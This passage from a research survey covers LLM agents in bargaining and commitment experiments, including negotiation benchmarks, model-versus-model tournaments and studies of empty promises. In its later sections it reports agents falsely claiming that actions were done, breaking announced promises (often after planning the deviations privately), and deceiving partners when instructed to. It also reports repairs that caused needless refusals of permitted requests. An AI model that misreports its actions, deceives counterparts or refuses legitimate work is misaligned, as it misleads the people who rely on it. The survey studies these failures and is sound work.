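GPT-5 gained only about 0.05 when the prompt contained the rules and the family settings, a large advantage that nobody has when dealing with a real seller. It remained about 0.30 below the oracle. The oracle's view of the tone and posture probably explains little of this gap, since these signals reveal nothing in two of the six families and are always the same in a third. Most of the remaining difference seems to come from the calculation needed to update beliefs over hundreds of possible types and plan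 up to ten rounds ahead. This looks like a general reasoning limit, even though it shows up as a failure to deal with hidden information. Letting the agent run code on the rules would test this directly, but the experiments did not include such a test.

Better instructions recovered part of the loss. Zhang and colleagues used GEPA, an automatic method in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's prompt based on its results. The final prompt told GPT-5, running at low reasoning effort, to open aggressively and then concede in small, shrinking steps. It closed 38% of the gap to the oracle on 1,800 test episodes and 25% on a smaller validation set. The agent made fewer deals but got better prices in them.

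### Amazon prices and a running bank balance

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 11 of the models, using the price histories of 831 Amazon products, to check that the results did not depend on invented prices. The agent saw a product description and the product's usual price, and the hidden reservation values lay around that price. The allowed price range was much wider than in the original test, and the zone where a deal was possible typically covered only 1.3% of it, compared with about a quarter before.

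The ranking of the models stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. Most of the stronger models held steady or improved slightly, while several weaker ones fell sharply. Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 0.604 to 0.492 and GPT-4o-mini from 0.189 to 0.086. The penalty from informative messages shrank for all 11 models, perhaps because the usual price gave them a more reliable reference. Only the prices came from the real world, and the counterpart followed the same rules as before, so the test does not show how the models would perform against actual Amazon sellers.

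Another extension turned each negotiation into a purchase for resale, with costs and quantities. Over 192 purchases, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, compared with $48,776 for the best fixed rule. Opus missed 29% of the available profit, while GPT-4o-mini missed 80% and lost money on about a third of the deals it closed.

In the multi-period version, the agent carries its cash and its beliefs about each supplier from one deal to the next. It pays a fixed cost per period and another for every round of bargaining, and the session ends if the cash runs out. The five strongest of the seven models tested, including GPT-5.5, survived every session and finished with an average of $380 to $443. Grok 4.20 did almost as well as GPT-5.5 in single negotiations but averaged only $110 here, because it went bankrupt in one session out of four. GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of its sessions and averaged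 about $21. With so few sessions, one bankruptcy changes an average a lot, so these results are stronger evidence that small losses can accumulate than they are of the size of the gaps between models.

### What a scripted counterpart leaves out

Zhang and colleagues based the program's behavior on themes in negotiation research, but they did not fit it to data on how people bargain. The program often accepts a price that gives it no gain, and an agent can make insulting offers for the first four rounds without any risk that the program will leave. An agent trained against this program could learn to exploit these quirks and do worse with people.

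The program's formulas for accepting an offer or setting a price don't use anything the agent writes, so the agent gets no credit for a persuasive argument, a credible threat or a question about the seller's deadline. The program also cannot invent a rival buyer or use other deceptions that a real counterpart might try.

The script also removes much of the classical problem of hidden information. Unlike the traders in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, the program has no incentive to misstate its valuation. It moves toward its reservation value at a rate set by its type, even if moving more slowly would earn it more. An agent can therefore get most of the surplus by interpreting the program's offers correctly, which would be much harder against a seller that knew the agent was doing this.

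Games whose equilibrium can be calculated also provide a known standard. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* uses auctions, markets and public goods games. It compares language models' results with the equilibrium and with the results they get against rational and adversarial opponents. Unlike the program, these opponents can respond strategically, but the games have to be simple enough to solve. TERMS-Bench is also simple in that it covers only a single price, so it cannot show whether an agent would miss a trade-off between delivery and payment dates.

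## General capability and bargaining results

If weak calculation explains much of the value that agents lose, models that reason better should bargain better. Much of the earlier work compared language models with people. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng et al., 2024) instead compared them with the fully rational agents of economic theory, on whether a deal closed and at what price. Several later studies had models bargain with one another and ranked them by what they won.

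An agent can do well in such a contest and still miss available gains. Suppose a strong buyer gets the machine for 76 from a weak seller who would have taken 70. The buyer has clearly beaten the seller, winning 24 of the surplus of 30, but it paid 6 more than it had to. If neither agent thought of exchanging early delivery for prompt payment, they also missed a joint gain of 15. A stronger buyer might pay 72 and rank higher, but the two principals together would be no better off.

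### A tournament of 15,000 negotiations

*Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (Newsroom America, December 2026) reported on research in which five leading models bargained with one another, but did not name the models or the winner. The research is very probably *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), which matches it in university, number of models and number of negotiations. It does not extend *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), another negotiation test from Yale with different authors and rules.

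In the tournament, each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. A deal was feasible for 400 of them. The seller posted a price, and the two sides took turns for up to ten rounds. They made binding offers through a tool, separately from their chat, so it was clear which prices were real offers. The table shows each model's average share of the surplus when a deal was feasible, counting a failed negotiation as zero.

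| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its reservation value, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, and its high opening did not keep it from closing 96% of feasible deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest among buyers but closed only 86%, the lowest rate of any buyer. Five models are too few to show that the opening price explains o3's results. Every agent's prompt also recommended an aggressive opening, so o3 may have won partly by following that advice more closely.

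Models differed mainly in how they split the surplus. Across all pairings, about 94% of feasible deals closed, so when price was the only term, a better negotiator could add little to the total surplus. A model's advantage also depended on its opponent. In completed deals, o3 as a buyer got 61.8% of the surplus against DeepSeek-V3 but only 32.3% against another o3. If every seller switched to o3, buyers already using it would lose much of their gain.

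Strong models also have an edge in other markets. In Anthropic's office market, they got better prices for used goods. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that in retail negotiations, buyers with the weaker agent paid around 2% more than when the agents were equally capable.

For the 200 products with no feasible deal, one side could gain from an agreement while the two sides together lost. If the buyer of the machine will pay at most 65, the seller needs at least 70, and they agree on 62, the buyer gains 3 and the seller loses 8, a combined loss of 5. When o3 was the buyer, sellers accepted a price below their own limit in 5% of negotiations over these products. The rate was 11.5% for GPT-4.1 and 9.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while o3 never did so as a seller against itself. More capable agents seem to have been better at keeping to their own limits, but also at pushing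 weaker agents past theirs.

### What a ranking can measure

PieArena has two parties negotiate cases adapted from MBA courses, exchanging messages for up to six rounds. The cases include the price of a service, a job offer with several terms, and a license whose payments depend on an approval. Zhu and colleagues began with 326 models and removed those that failed practical tests, such as whether a model walks away when no deal is feasible. They added some newer models during this process and ended up with 13.

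To rank the models, they estimated a skill θ for each one from its share of the surplus in every negotiation. The expected share of model i against model j is

1 / (1 + e^−η), where η = θᵢ − θⱼ + first-speaker effect + role effect.

If one model's skill is 0.4 higher and neither side has another advantage, it should get about 60% of the surplus. If its role also carries a disadvantage of 0.4, the expected split is even. Actual shares vary around the expected share, following a beta distribution. The method fits all the negotiations at once, so their order doesn't affect the results, unlike with Elo ratings. Winning 95% of the surplus also counts for more than winning 55%, whereas a simple count of wins would treat them the same.

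The formula uses only differences in skill, so adding 1 to every model's θ changes no prediction. The ranking therefore cannot show whether the models as a group are getting closer to the best possible play. That progress can be measured against a fixed standard, such as the oracle in TERMS-Bench. Even the top model on that benchmark fell about a quarter short of the oracle.

GPT-5 clearly led when price was the only issue, but several leading models were too close to separate when there were more terms. Bargaining rank did not simply follow arithmetic skill. GPT-5.2's calculations were always correct and Grok-4's were correct 93.5% of the time, compared with 15.3% for Grok-3 and 5.4% for GPT-4.1, yet Grok-3 still finished around the middle of the field. Calculation accuracy improved much more between generations than bargaining results did.

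### GPT-5 against business students

Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5 negotiate with students who were finishing an MBA negotiation course. In a property sale where only the price was negotiable, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average, leaving the students 39.7%. This analysis covered 68 sessions, balanced by who spoke first and whether GPT-5 had scaffolding, meaning extra software that organises a model's work. GPT-5 took a significantly larger share than the students with or without scaffolding.

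However, GPT-5 was always the buyer and the students were always the sellers. If the case favored buyers, some of the 60.3% was due to GPT-5's role. Swapping roles in half of the sessions would have shown whether this was so.

In the second case, a negotiation over a job offer with several terms, roles were assigned at random. The students had just received coaching on trading one term for another, and GPT-5 had scaffolding. The students got 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 got 46.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. With 40 sessions, the test could have missed a real advantage of several percentage points for either side, so it shows that GPT-5 could compete with trained students but doesn't establish that it was as good as they were.

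### Joint gains and scaffolding

Zhu and colleagues measured how much value negotiators create together by pairing each model with a copy of itself to negotiate another job offer. Twenty-three pairs of students negotiated the same case. One part of the scaffolding tracked what the counterpart seemed to want, and the other set goals and tactics for each round. A score of 1 in the table means the pair achieved the largest joint surplus available.

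| Negotiators | Without scaffolding | With scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| Business students | 0.874 | not applicable |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

Without scaffolding, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 did significantly better than the students, while several models did significantly worse. No model did significantly worse than the students with scaffolding. GPT-5 gained little from scaffolding partly because it had only 0.04 left to gain. But it closed only a quarter of that gap, while Claude Opus 4.5 closed about half of its own gap and Grok-3 about three quarters. These fractions are rough because they are based on 20 negotiations per model.

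Claude Opus 4.5's results are some evidence against the idea that scaffolding mainly helps weak models. It was among the best when models competed over several terms, but when it bargained with a copy of itself without scaffolding, the two left a fifth of the joint surplus unclaimed. A model that is good at winning a share of the surplus can evidently still be poor at finding trades that increase the total.

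The improvement suggests that such models could find better trades but often didn't look for them. In the ten-term car sale, requiring a plan before each offer brought no such improvement, but a list of the counterpart's priorities did. PieArena's tracking step estimates those priorities, which may be why its scaffolding worked better than the required plan, although the two tests also used different models and cases.

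Scaffolding also moved some weaker models up the competitive ranking. ERNIE-4.5, for instance, rose from 12th to 7th in the cases with several terms. But scaffolding made arithmetic harder for other models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in those cases fell from 80.0% to 56.8%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra notes and plans overloaded a prompt that already contained long instructions and scoring rules.

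### Reasoning switched on and off

In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025) turned written reasoning on and off to try to separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between models. Copies of the same model played three games together in English, German and Italian.

In Deal or No Deal, the players divide a set of items that they value differently. They submit their final claims in secret and get nothing if the claims conflict. In Clean Up, each player sees only its own grid of objects, and the players must make the two grids match. In Air Balloon Survival, the players have private values for items and must agree on which to keep on a sinking balloon without exceeding a weight limit.

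The table shows average scores out of 100 for the English versions.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.5 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.1 | 89.9 |
| Claude 4 | 66.1 | 87.9 |
| Qwen-3 80B | 19.4 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.5 | 10.2 |

Hakimov and colleagues report that GPT-5 improved by 31.4% overall, which appears to mean points on this scale, while its cost rose by nearly 400%. A principal would therefore pay almost five times as much for each negotiation, which could be worthwhile for a large contract but not for a used book.

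Llama is the exception, but its "reasoning on" version is a separate model that DeepSeek trained further to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model. That training may have damaged other abilities the games require. The same caution applies to Qwen, which also comes in separate versions for the two modes.

The scores measure joint success. In the balloon game, for example, a pair's score is the harmonic mean of how well each player did relative to its best possible selection. If one player reaches 0.9 and the other 0.3, the pair scores 0.45, compared with an ordinary average of 0.6. The scores therefore do not show whether a reasoning agent would win more from a counterpart that lacked reasoning.

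Some of the improvement probably has little to do with strategy. The score multiplies the quality of play by the percentage of games finished within the rules, and Deal or No Deal ends at once if a player breaks the message format. A model that reasons first may make fewer formatting mistakes. Claude 4 scored 90.1 in that game without reasoning, while GPT-5 scored 32.3, so reasoning was not always necessary for a good result.

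The open-weight models reasoned in English even when they negotiated in German or Italian, while the leading commercial models reasoned in the language of the negotiation. The switch to English is a practical problem for principals who want to check how their agent reached a deal.

### First offers and different styles

Models that achieve better joint results may still have poor bargaining habits. *The Illusion of Rationality* reports that stronger models do not converge on a single rational strategy. In its main test, six models bargained over an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer, and each model played 120 games in each role. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a strong seller but a weak buyer. GPT-4.1 mini bargained much worse than GPT-4.1, despite similar scores on general benchmarks.

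Any price between 40 and 60 suits both sides, so different bargaining styles are not in themselves evidence of irrationality. A seller that holds out for 55 and one that settles for 50 may both be reasonable, depending on how they expect buyers to behave.

Final prices also tended to stay close to the first offer, and this finding is harder to dismiss. When models played 100 games against themselves, the correlation between the first proposal and the final price was about 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The final price therefore followed the first offer more closely for Gemini, the more successful bargainer of the two. These are only correlations, and two models are too few to show that the tendency grows with capability, but it did not disappear in the stronger model.

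The models' habit of opening at 50 was also fairly harmless in these games. Sellers' costs ranged from 20 to 40 and buyers' limits from 60 to 80, so a price of 50 always suited both sides and, on average, split the surplus evenly. In a market where costs ran up to 70, a seller that opened at 50 would sometimes offer to sell at a loss. Tests with unusual price ranges would show whether models adjust their openings when 50 no longer suits both sides.

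### Simple programs as competitors

A model can match people at bargaining without playing well. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several frontier language models and programs built around Bayesian updating in the same bargaining games. The people and the language models obtained similar total surpluses within their own groups. The Bayesian programs extracted the most surplus, with aggressive proposals that other players often rejected.

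Much simpler programs can beat small language models. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) adapts a 1985 card game in which four players compete for sets of animals over 50 to 60 turns. A player's score is the total value of its completed sets multiplied by the number of those sets. Three sets worth a total of 1,250 therefore beat two sets worth a total of 1,800, by 3,750 points to 3,600.

Players acquire animals in two ways. In an auction, the seller can accept the highest bid or pay that amount to keep the animal. In a trade challenge, one player offers another a face-down pile of money cards for an animal. The other can accept without looking or make a hidden counteroffer, in which case they swap the money and the higher offer wins. Some money cards are worth 0, so a thick pile may be a bluff. Nobody gives change, so a player who pays 60 with a 100 card loses the full 100.

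Seven low-cost models and three programs played 242 games. TrackerAgent recorded every public event and used the record to estimate what opponents could afford. SetRaceAgent pursued complete sets aggressively, and EconomyAgent limited its spending. None of the three programs learned from experience. In the overall ranking, TrackerAgent finished above six of the models and SetRaceAgent above five, although TrackerAgent's lead over Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was well within the margin of error.

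Games between one model and three programs give a clearer comparison, because four equally good players would each win 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash won 67.9% of these games and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won 50.0%. The win rate was 14.3% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 10.7% for DeepSeek v3.2 and 7.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite won none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played only four such games and won one.

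Müller and Müller used the logs to explain many of the losses. Models bid more money than they had, which revealed their wealth to everyone and restarted the auction. They bid against themselves and started trade challenges when they had no money. They also adapted poorly to what their opponents owned, even though they could keep notes and their prompts contained the same public information that TrackerAgent used. These are mostly bookkeeping failures, which suggests a general reasoning limit that a few lines of code could ease.

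Skill in single trades did not make up for poor money management. Bargaining was scored by dividing the lowest offer that would have won a trade challenge by what the winner paid. If the loser offered 50 and the winner paid 150 when 60 would have been enough, the score was 60/150, or 0.4. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano scored highest, at about 0.4, while the programs TrackerAgent and SetRaceAgent scored only 0.2 to 0.25. But the programs earned far more points per coin spent over the whole game, so a test of isolated negotiations would have favored the two language models even though they lost.

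All seven models ran at low reasoning effort, with a limit of 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) per response, so the results are weak evidence about the best models available. Hakimov and colleagues' results suggest that more reasoning could prevent some of these mistakes. It would add more computation here than in a short negotiation, because an agent has to act dozens of times and makes another call to the model every turn to update its notes.

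## Promises that are broken or cannot be kept

Suppose the buyer and seller have agreed on a price for the machine and the seller's agent has promised delivery by Friday, but nothing arrives. The agent may have sold the machine to someone who offered more, or it may have lost track of the delivery among its other work. It may also be a chatbot with no link to any delivery system, which could never have kept the promise. In Singh's sense of commitment, the seller owes the buyer the machine in every case, but the remedies differ. A penalty gives an agent with a better offer a reason to deliver, but it does little for an agent that forgot and nothing for a chatbot that cannot ship anything.

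### Announcements in six games

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied announcements that agents could honor. A model read the rules of a game, an action it had supposedly announced in public, and the other players' announcements, then chose its real action in private. The announcements were cheap talk, so breaking one carried no penalty.

| Game | Choice | Payoffs |
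|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | Volunteers get 0 and the rest get 1, but if nobody volunteers, everyone gets −5 |
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | The diners split the bill equally, so each pays only part of the cost of an expensive dish |
| El Farol Bar | Go or stay home | Going pays 10 if fewer than half go and −5 otherwise; staying home pays 0 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Players keep their catch unless the total exceeds three fish per player, in which case the lake collapses and all get 0 |
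| Public Goods | Contribute 0 to 5 tokens | The pool grows by half and the players share it equally |
| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5 | Each player gets three times the lowest effort, minus twice their own |

The nine models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all older than today's frontier models. They played in groups of three to five, but only one model decided at a time, and the other players were represented only by their announced actions. On average, the models departed from their own announced action in 56.6% of cases, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

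### Four kinds of deviation

Shi and colleagues classified each deviation by comparing its result with what would have happened if the agent had done what it announced, assuming that the other agents did what they announced. The last column shows how often models chose each kind of deviation when it was possible.

| Kind | Agent's payoff | Group's welfare | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Rises or stays the same | 72.9% |
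| Selfish | Rises | Falls | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Falls or stays the same | Rises | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Falls or stays the same | Falls or stays the same | 19.3% |

In one example, three players share a lake that collapses if they catch more than 9 fish in total. The agent has announced a catch of 2 and the other two have announced 4 each, for a total of 10.

| Agent's catch | Total | Lake | Agent's payoff | Kind |
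|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Survives | 0 | Altruistic |
| 1 | 9 | Survives | 1 | Win-win |
| 2, as announced | 10 | Collapses | 0 | No deviation |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 11 to 13 | Collapses | 0 | No change |

The other two kinds of deviation, selfish and sabotaging, are possible in other games. Suppose three Public Goods players have each announced a contribution of 5 tokens. If one of them contributes nothing, it raises its own payoff from 7.5 to 10 but shrinks the pool, so the deviation is selfish. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, if only one agent announces that it will volunteer and then it doesn't, every agent gets −5, including the one that broke its promise, so the deviation is sabotaging.

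The category rates are rough. Under the formal definition, catching 3 fish in the example would count as sabotaging, even though it changes nothing. The published rates for the four kinds add up to the total rate of deviation, which suggests they include some harmless choices like this. The results also include a few selfish deviations in the fishing game, where the rules make them impossible because a collapse leaves the agent with nothing.

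### Calculation without commitment

An agent that calculates correctly and gives its announcement no weight would deviate whenever doing so is profitable. In Public Goods, contributing nothing always gives the highest payoff, so such an agent would break every announcement except a contribution of 0. If the six possible announcements are equally common, it would deviate in five cases out of six, or 83%. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B all deviated at that rate.

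The same reasoning gives a benchmark for all six games. An agent that ignored its promises and always chose its best reply to the others' announcements would deviate about half the time in the three games with two actions and about five sixths of the time in the other three. Its average would be about 67%, which is also GPT-5 mini's overall rate. The headline figure of 56.6% is therefore below this benchmark, and it depends heavily on which games the experimenters chose.

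A model may rarely break promises because it honors its word or because it fails to find a better action, and either could explain Qwen3-30B's behavior. It kept every announcement in Public Goods. But in about 80% of Weakest Link cases, it also kept to its announcement when a change would have raised its payoff without harming the group.

Deviations that hurt the agent itself suggest either errors or failed gambles. Some models overfished a lake that would have survived the announced catches, which looks like an error. An agent that announces it will volunteer and then doesn't may instead be betting that someone else will. The classification counts this as sabotage only when nobody else has announced that they will volunteer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed its announcement in every three-player El Farol case. Reversing was profitable in half of these cases if the others did what they had announced,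 but Claude may have expected them to reverse too.

The models also gave brief reasons for their choices, which GPT-5.1 rated for awareness of the deviation. In about half of the 20,428 deviations, the reasons did not mention the announcement. In about one in six, they openly acknowledged a broken promise or discussed the announcement strategically. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem resembles unreflective pursuit of payoffs more than deliberate deception. However, a model asked for brief reasons may leave out something it considered. Some of the rated explanations may also not match the actions, since in one published example the model gave reasons for keeping its announcement of 0 fish, but the recorded catch was 5.

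### Whether an assigned announcement is a promise

The experimenters assigned these announcements by stating in the prompt that the model had announced the action. In the same prompt, they instructed the model to maximise its payout. A model that then chose the most profitable action was following its instructions, and it is debatable whether it broke a promise.

Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices. They argue that a model that abandons an assigned commitment would probably abandon its own too. This doesn't necessarily follow, because an agent that writes its own announcements can avoid announcing what it does not intend to do. But agents in business do inherit promises from earlier conversations, and the buyer still relies on them. Cases like the fishing example, where the other players would have been glad for the agent to catch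 1 fish instead of 2, are harder.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, let the agents write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, saw what the others had announced and then acted. When all five agents ran on the same model, the rate of broken announcements ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Weakest Link to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick in El Farol. Where the rates were highest, agents had already written more than 90% of their deviations into their private plans. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where it had planned only 4.5% of its deviations.

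These results weaken the objection that models break announcements only because someone else assigned the announcements. They also show that a broken announcement can be harmless. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which gave each of them about 3 points. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements almost as often but ordered the expensive dish and got 2 points each.

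Experience changed some models' behavior. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6% of them in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. In groups that mixed models, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, which caused payoff gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

### When non-binding messages help

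Non-binding messages can still improve play. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small open-weight models play four games for ten rounds each. The games ranged from the prisoner's dilemma to Harmony, in which cooperating is best whatever the other player does. In half of the matches, each agent sent the other a one-sentence message before every round. Agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages also made cooperation more common and raised average payoffs by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round, on a scale from 0 to 5.

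This does not contradict the high rates of broken announcements, because Lorè and colleagues measured whether an agent repeated its last action, not whether it did what it had said. The average also depends heavily on two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, which switched actions more than 90% of the time without messages, even in Harmony. The switching rate fell by only 14.5 points for Gemma 2 9B and 8.3 for Falcon 3 7B. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and increased it in five, all of which presented the game as a social or team interaction.

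Some of the benefit may have little to do with the messages' content. When Lorè and colleagues replayed Qwen's decisions with unrelated text in place of the partner's message, expected switching still fell by 7.4 points, compared with 12.9 points for the real message. But expected switching rose when they presented the unrelated text as coming from the partner.

Messages are most clearly useful for repairing trust after a mistake. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), agents running on Gemma 3 12B played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma in which each move had a 10% chance of flipping by accident. With messages, an agent could explain that it had not meant to defect. After both players had defected, agents with no special instructions about honesty returned to cooperation 22% of the time, compared with 9% without messages. They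 broke only 1.1% of their promises to cooperate, although they aimed to maximise their own payoff. They would meet the same partner again, so they had a reason to want to be believed.

Agents instructed to be benevolent never broke a promise to cooperate, but they intended to cooperate in only about a third of rounds. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and their partners learned to stop cooperating with them.

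That defense is weaker when a group shares the benefits. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also had four agents maintain a supply of apples that all of them could harvest, whether or not they had helped maintain it. When the agents could send messages, a single deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 7.13 points per round, up from 3.76 without messages, while each benevolent agent's earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The benevolent agents could not cut off the deceiver without letting the shared supply run down.

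Even partners who want the same thing can do worse when they exchange messages. In *TextCraft* (2026), a strategy game for two teams of two, the strongest team did worse when its members could chat than when they could not. Trying to agree slowed them down and committed them to an expensive plan.

### Promises that no tool can keep

The agents in these games could always have done what they announced. Tang and colleagues studied promises that agents cannot keep. A promise about the future is feasible if the agent's tools, or the system it runs on, provide a way to keep it at the right time. Otherwise it is an empty commitment. For example, a chatbot that runs only when its user writes cannot send a reminder at 9 a.m. tomorrow. A chatbot without an email tool cannot email a summary, and one with no way to contact staff cannot arrange for a colleague to call.

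An agent can also break a promise that it was able to keep. If it has a scheduler but says "I'll remind you" without using it, the user will get no reminder. Tang and colleagues therefore checked whether the agent called a suitable tool in the same turn. They did not check the details of the call, so a reminder set for the wrong day would have passed.

In one study, four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters received 293 requests, such as reminders to pay the rent. A reply failed if it contained an empty commitment, made a feasible promise without the necessary tool call, or falsely claimed that the action was done. The models were not told when they would run or what they would remember.

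| Tools available | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Basic tools: clock, calculator and document search | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and memory across conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass requests to human staff | 23.7% |

Without tools, 37.2% of replies contained an empty commitment and 8.7% falsely claimed success. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in only 4.4% of its replies. Its rate was low mostly because it explained what it could not do. It also judged the replies, including its own, so the size of the difference is somewhat uncertain.

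The 45.9% figure probably overstates the failure rate in ordinary use. The automatic checker flagged some replies that human reviewers considered acceptable, and a conservative correction lowers the figure to 31.5%. In addition, more than half of the requests were written for the test, and these produced failures more often than requests taken from voice assistants or customer support.

The small models failed partly because they lacked tools, since a scheduler made many of the same promises possible to keep. But GPT-6.1 Sol rarely made impossible promises even without tools, so a better model can avoid the failure by recognising its limits. The agents had nothing to gain by breaking a promise, so neither result involves unwillingness to keep one.

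Promises without the necessary call were less common. When the small models had a scheduler, they did not make the call for 7.6% of the promises that required one, excluding replies that mainly asked for a missing detail such as the time. The rate for GPT-6.1 Sol was 1.2%, with a margin of error that includes zero.

### Repairs and needless refusals

Tang and colleagues tested three repairs on the small models. The first added a few sentences to the prompt explaining what the agent could do after its reply. The second gave the agent explicit rules, such as never to promise a later action without scheduling it. The third ran the checker on every finished reply and had the model rewrite those that failed. A repair can also make an agent refuse requests it could have fulfilled, so the table includes these refusals. All figures are changes in percentage points.

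| Repair | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the agent's abilities | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Explicit rules | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Checking and rewriting | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

The facts helped when the agent had no tools, because it could replace an empty promise with an honest refusal. They did not get the agent to use a scheduler when it had one. The rules led some models to decline reminders that they could have set. Rewriting gave the best results when the agent had a scheduler, but it requires checking every reply, and it increased needless refusals by 5 points when the extra tool was memory.

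Rewriting also leaves the original tool calls unchanged. If the agent did not schedule a reminder, the new reply is accurate, but the user still has no reminder. A system could instead detect the missing call and prompt the agent to make it before replying. None of the three repairs did this.

### Delayed intentions

An agent may have every tool it needs and still fail to act when the time comes. Psychologists call the ability to carry out an intention at a later moment prospective memory. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested this ability with a simulated week in which an agent made everyday choices while keeping track of 81 tasks. Some were due at a set time and others after an event, such as an appointment becoming available. The agent saw the clock, its email and other sources of news only when it checked them.

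The score, called F1, penalises both missed tasks and actions that were not due:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong + missed).

An agent that completed 60 of the 81 tasks on time and took 20 wrong actions would score 120/161, or about 75%.

Eight models averaged 60.0% without any aids. The best setup let the agent switch on periodic reminders to check for news, which raised the average to 65.1%. GPT-5.4 reached 79.1% with this setup. But agents completed at most 50.0% of tasks that carried over from one day to another and at most 47.2% of tasks whose instructions had changed. The week included few tasks of these kinds, so these two percentages are imprecise.

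Automatic reminders every 30 minutes did not solve the problem. They produced the best result on changed tasks but raised the number of wrong actions across the eight models from 178 with optional reminders to 489. A running to-do list reduced wrong actions and raised the average score to 62.8%, but agents with the list completed fewer of the tasks that carried over between days.

A model can fail in these ways even when it can still recall the relevant information. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conversations in which a user mentioned something that mattered later. For example, a user might mention putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi and, many messages later, say they had arrived. Frontier models correctly answered direct questions about such details, such as where the cello was, about 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. They were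 less reliable at mentioning the details without being asked. GPT-4.1 gave the needed warning in 73% of short conversations and 51% of those with 40,000 tokens. When the user made another request at the moment the warning was needed, the rate in short conversations fell to 37%.

GPT-5.2 did much better with extensive reasoning, giving the warning in 98% of short conversations and 92% of those with a competing request. But when the user had already dealt with the problem, it correctly stayed silent only 44% of the time, so some of its success may come from a tendency to warn whether or not a warning is needed. Users had not asked for reminders and the models had not promised any, so the test measures whether a model detects that it should act, which is only one part of keeping a promise.

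Questioning and reminding the seller's agent could help show why it did not deliver the machine it promised. If the agent cannot state what it owes the buyer, the promise has disappeared from its working record. If it can, but delivers only after a reminder, it did not notice that delivery was due. If it remembers the promise, has the means to deliver and still refuses after a reminder, the likely problem is its incentives or instructions. Failures to remember or notice can also occur when an agent works alone, so they are mainly general reasoning limits. Refusing to deliver is closer to the classical commitment problem.

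### Keeping a record of promises

One remedy for forgotten promises is to store them explicitly, much as older agent designs stored goals. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PRO-MEMORY, a system that stores each pending intention as a separate record. The record lists the goal, any condition for acting on it, whether the task recurs, and links to the supporting messages. When something new happens, the system checks the relevant records and decides whether to act, look for more information or wait.

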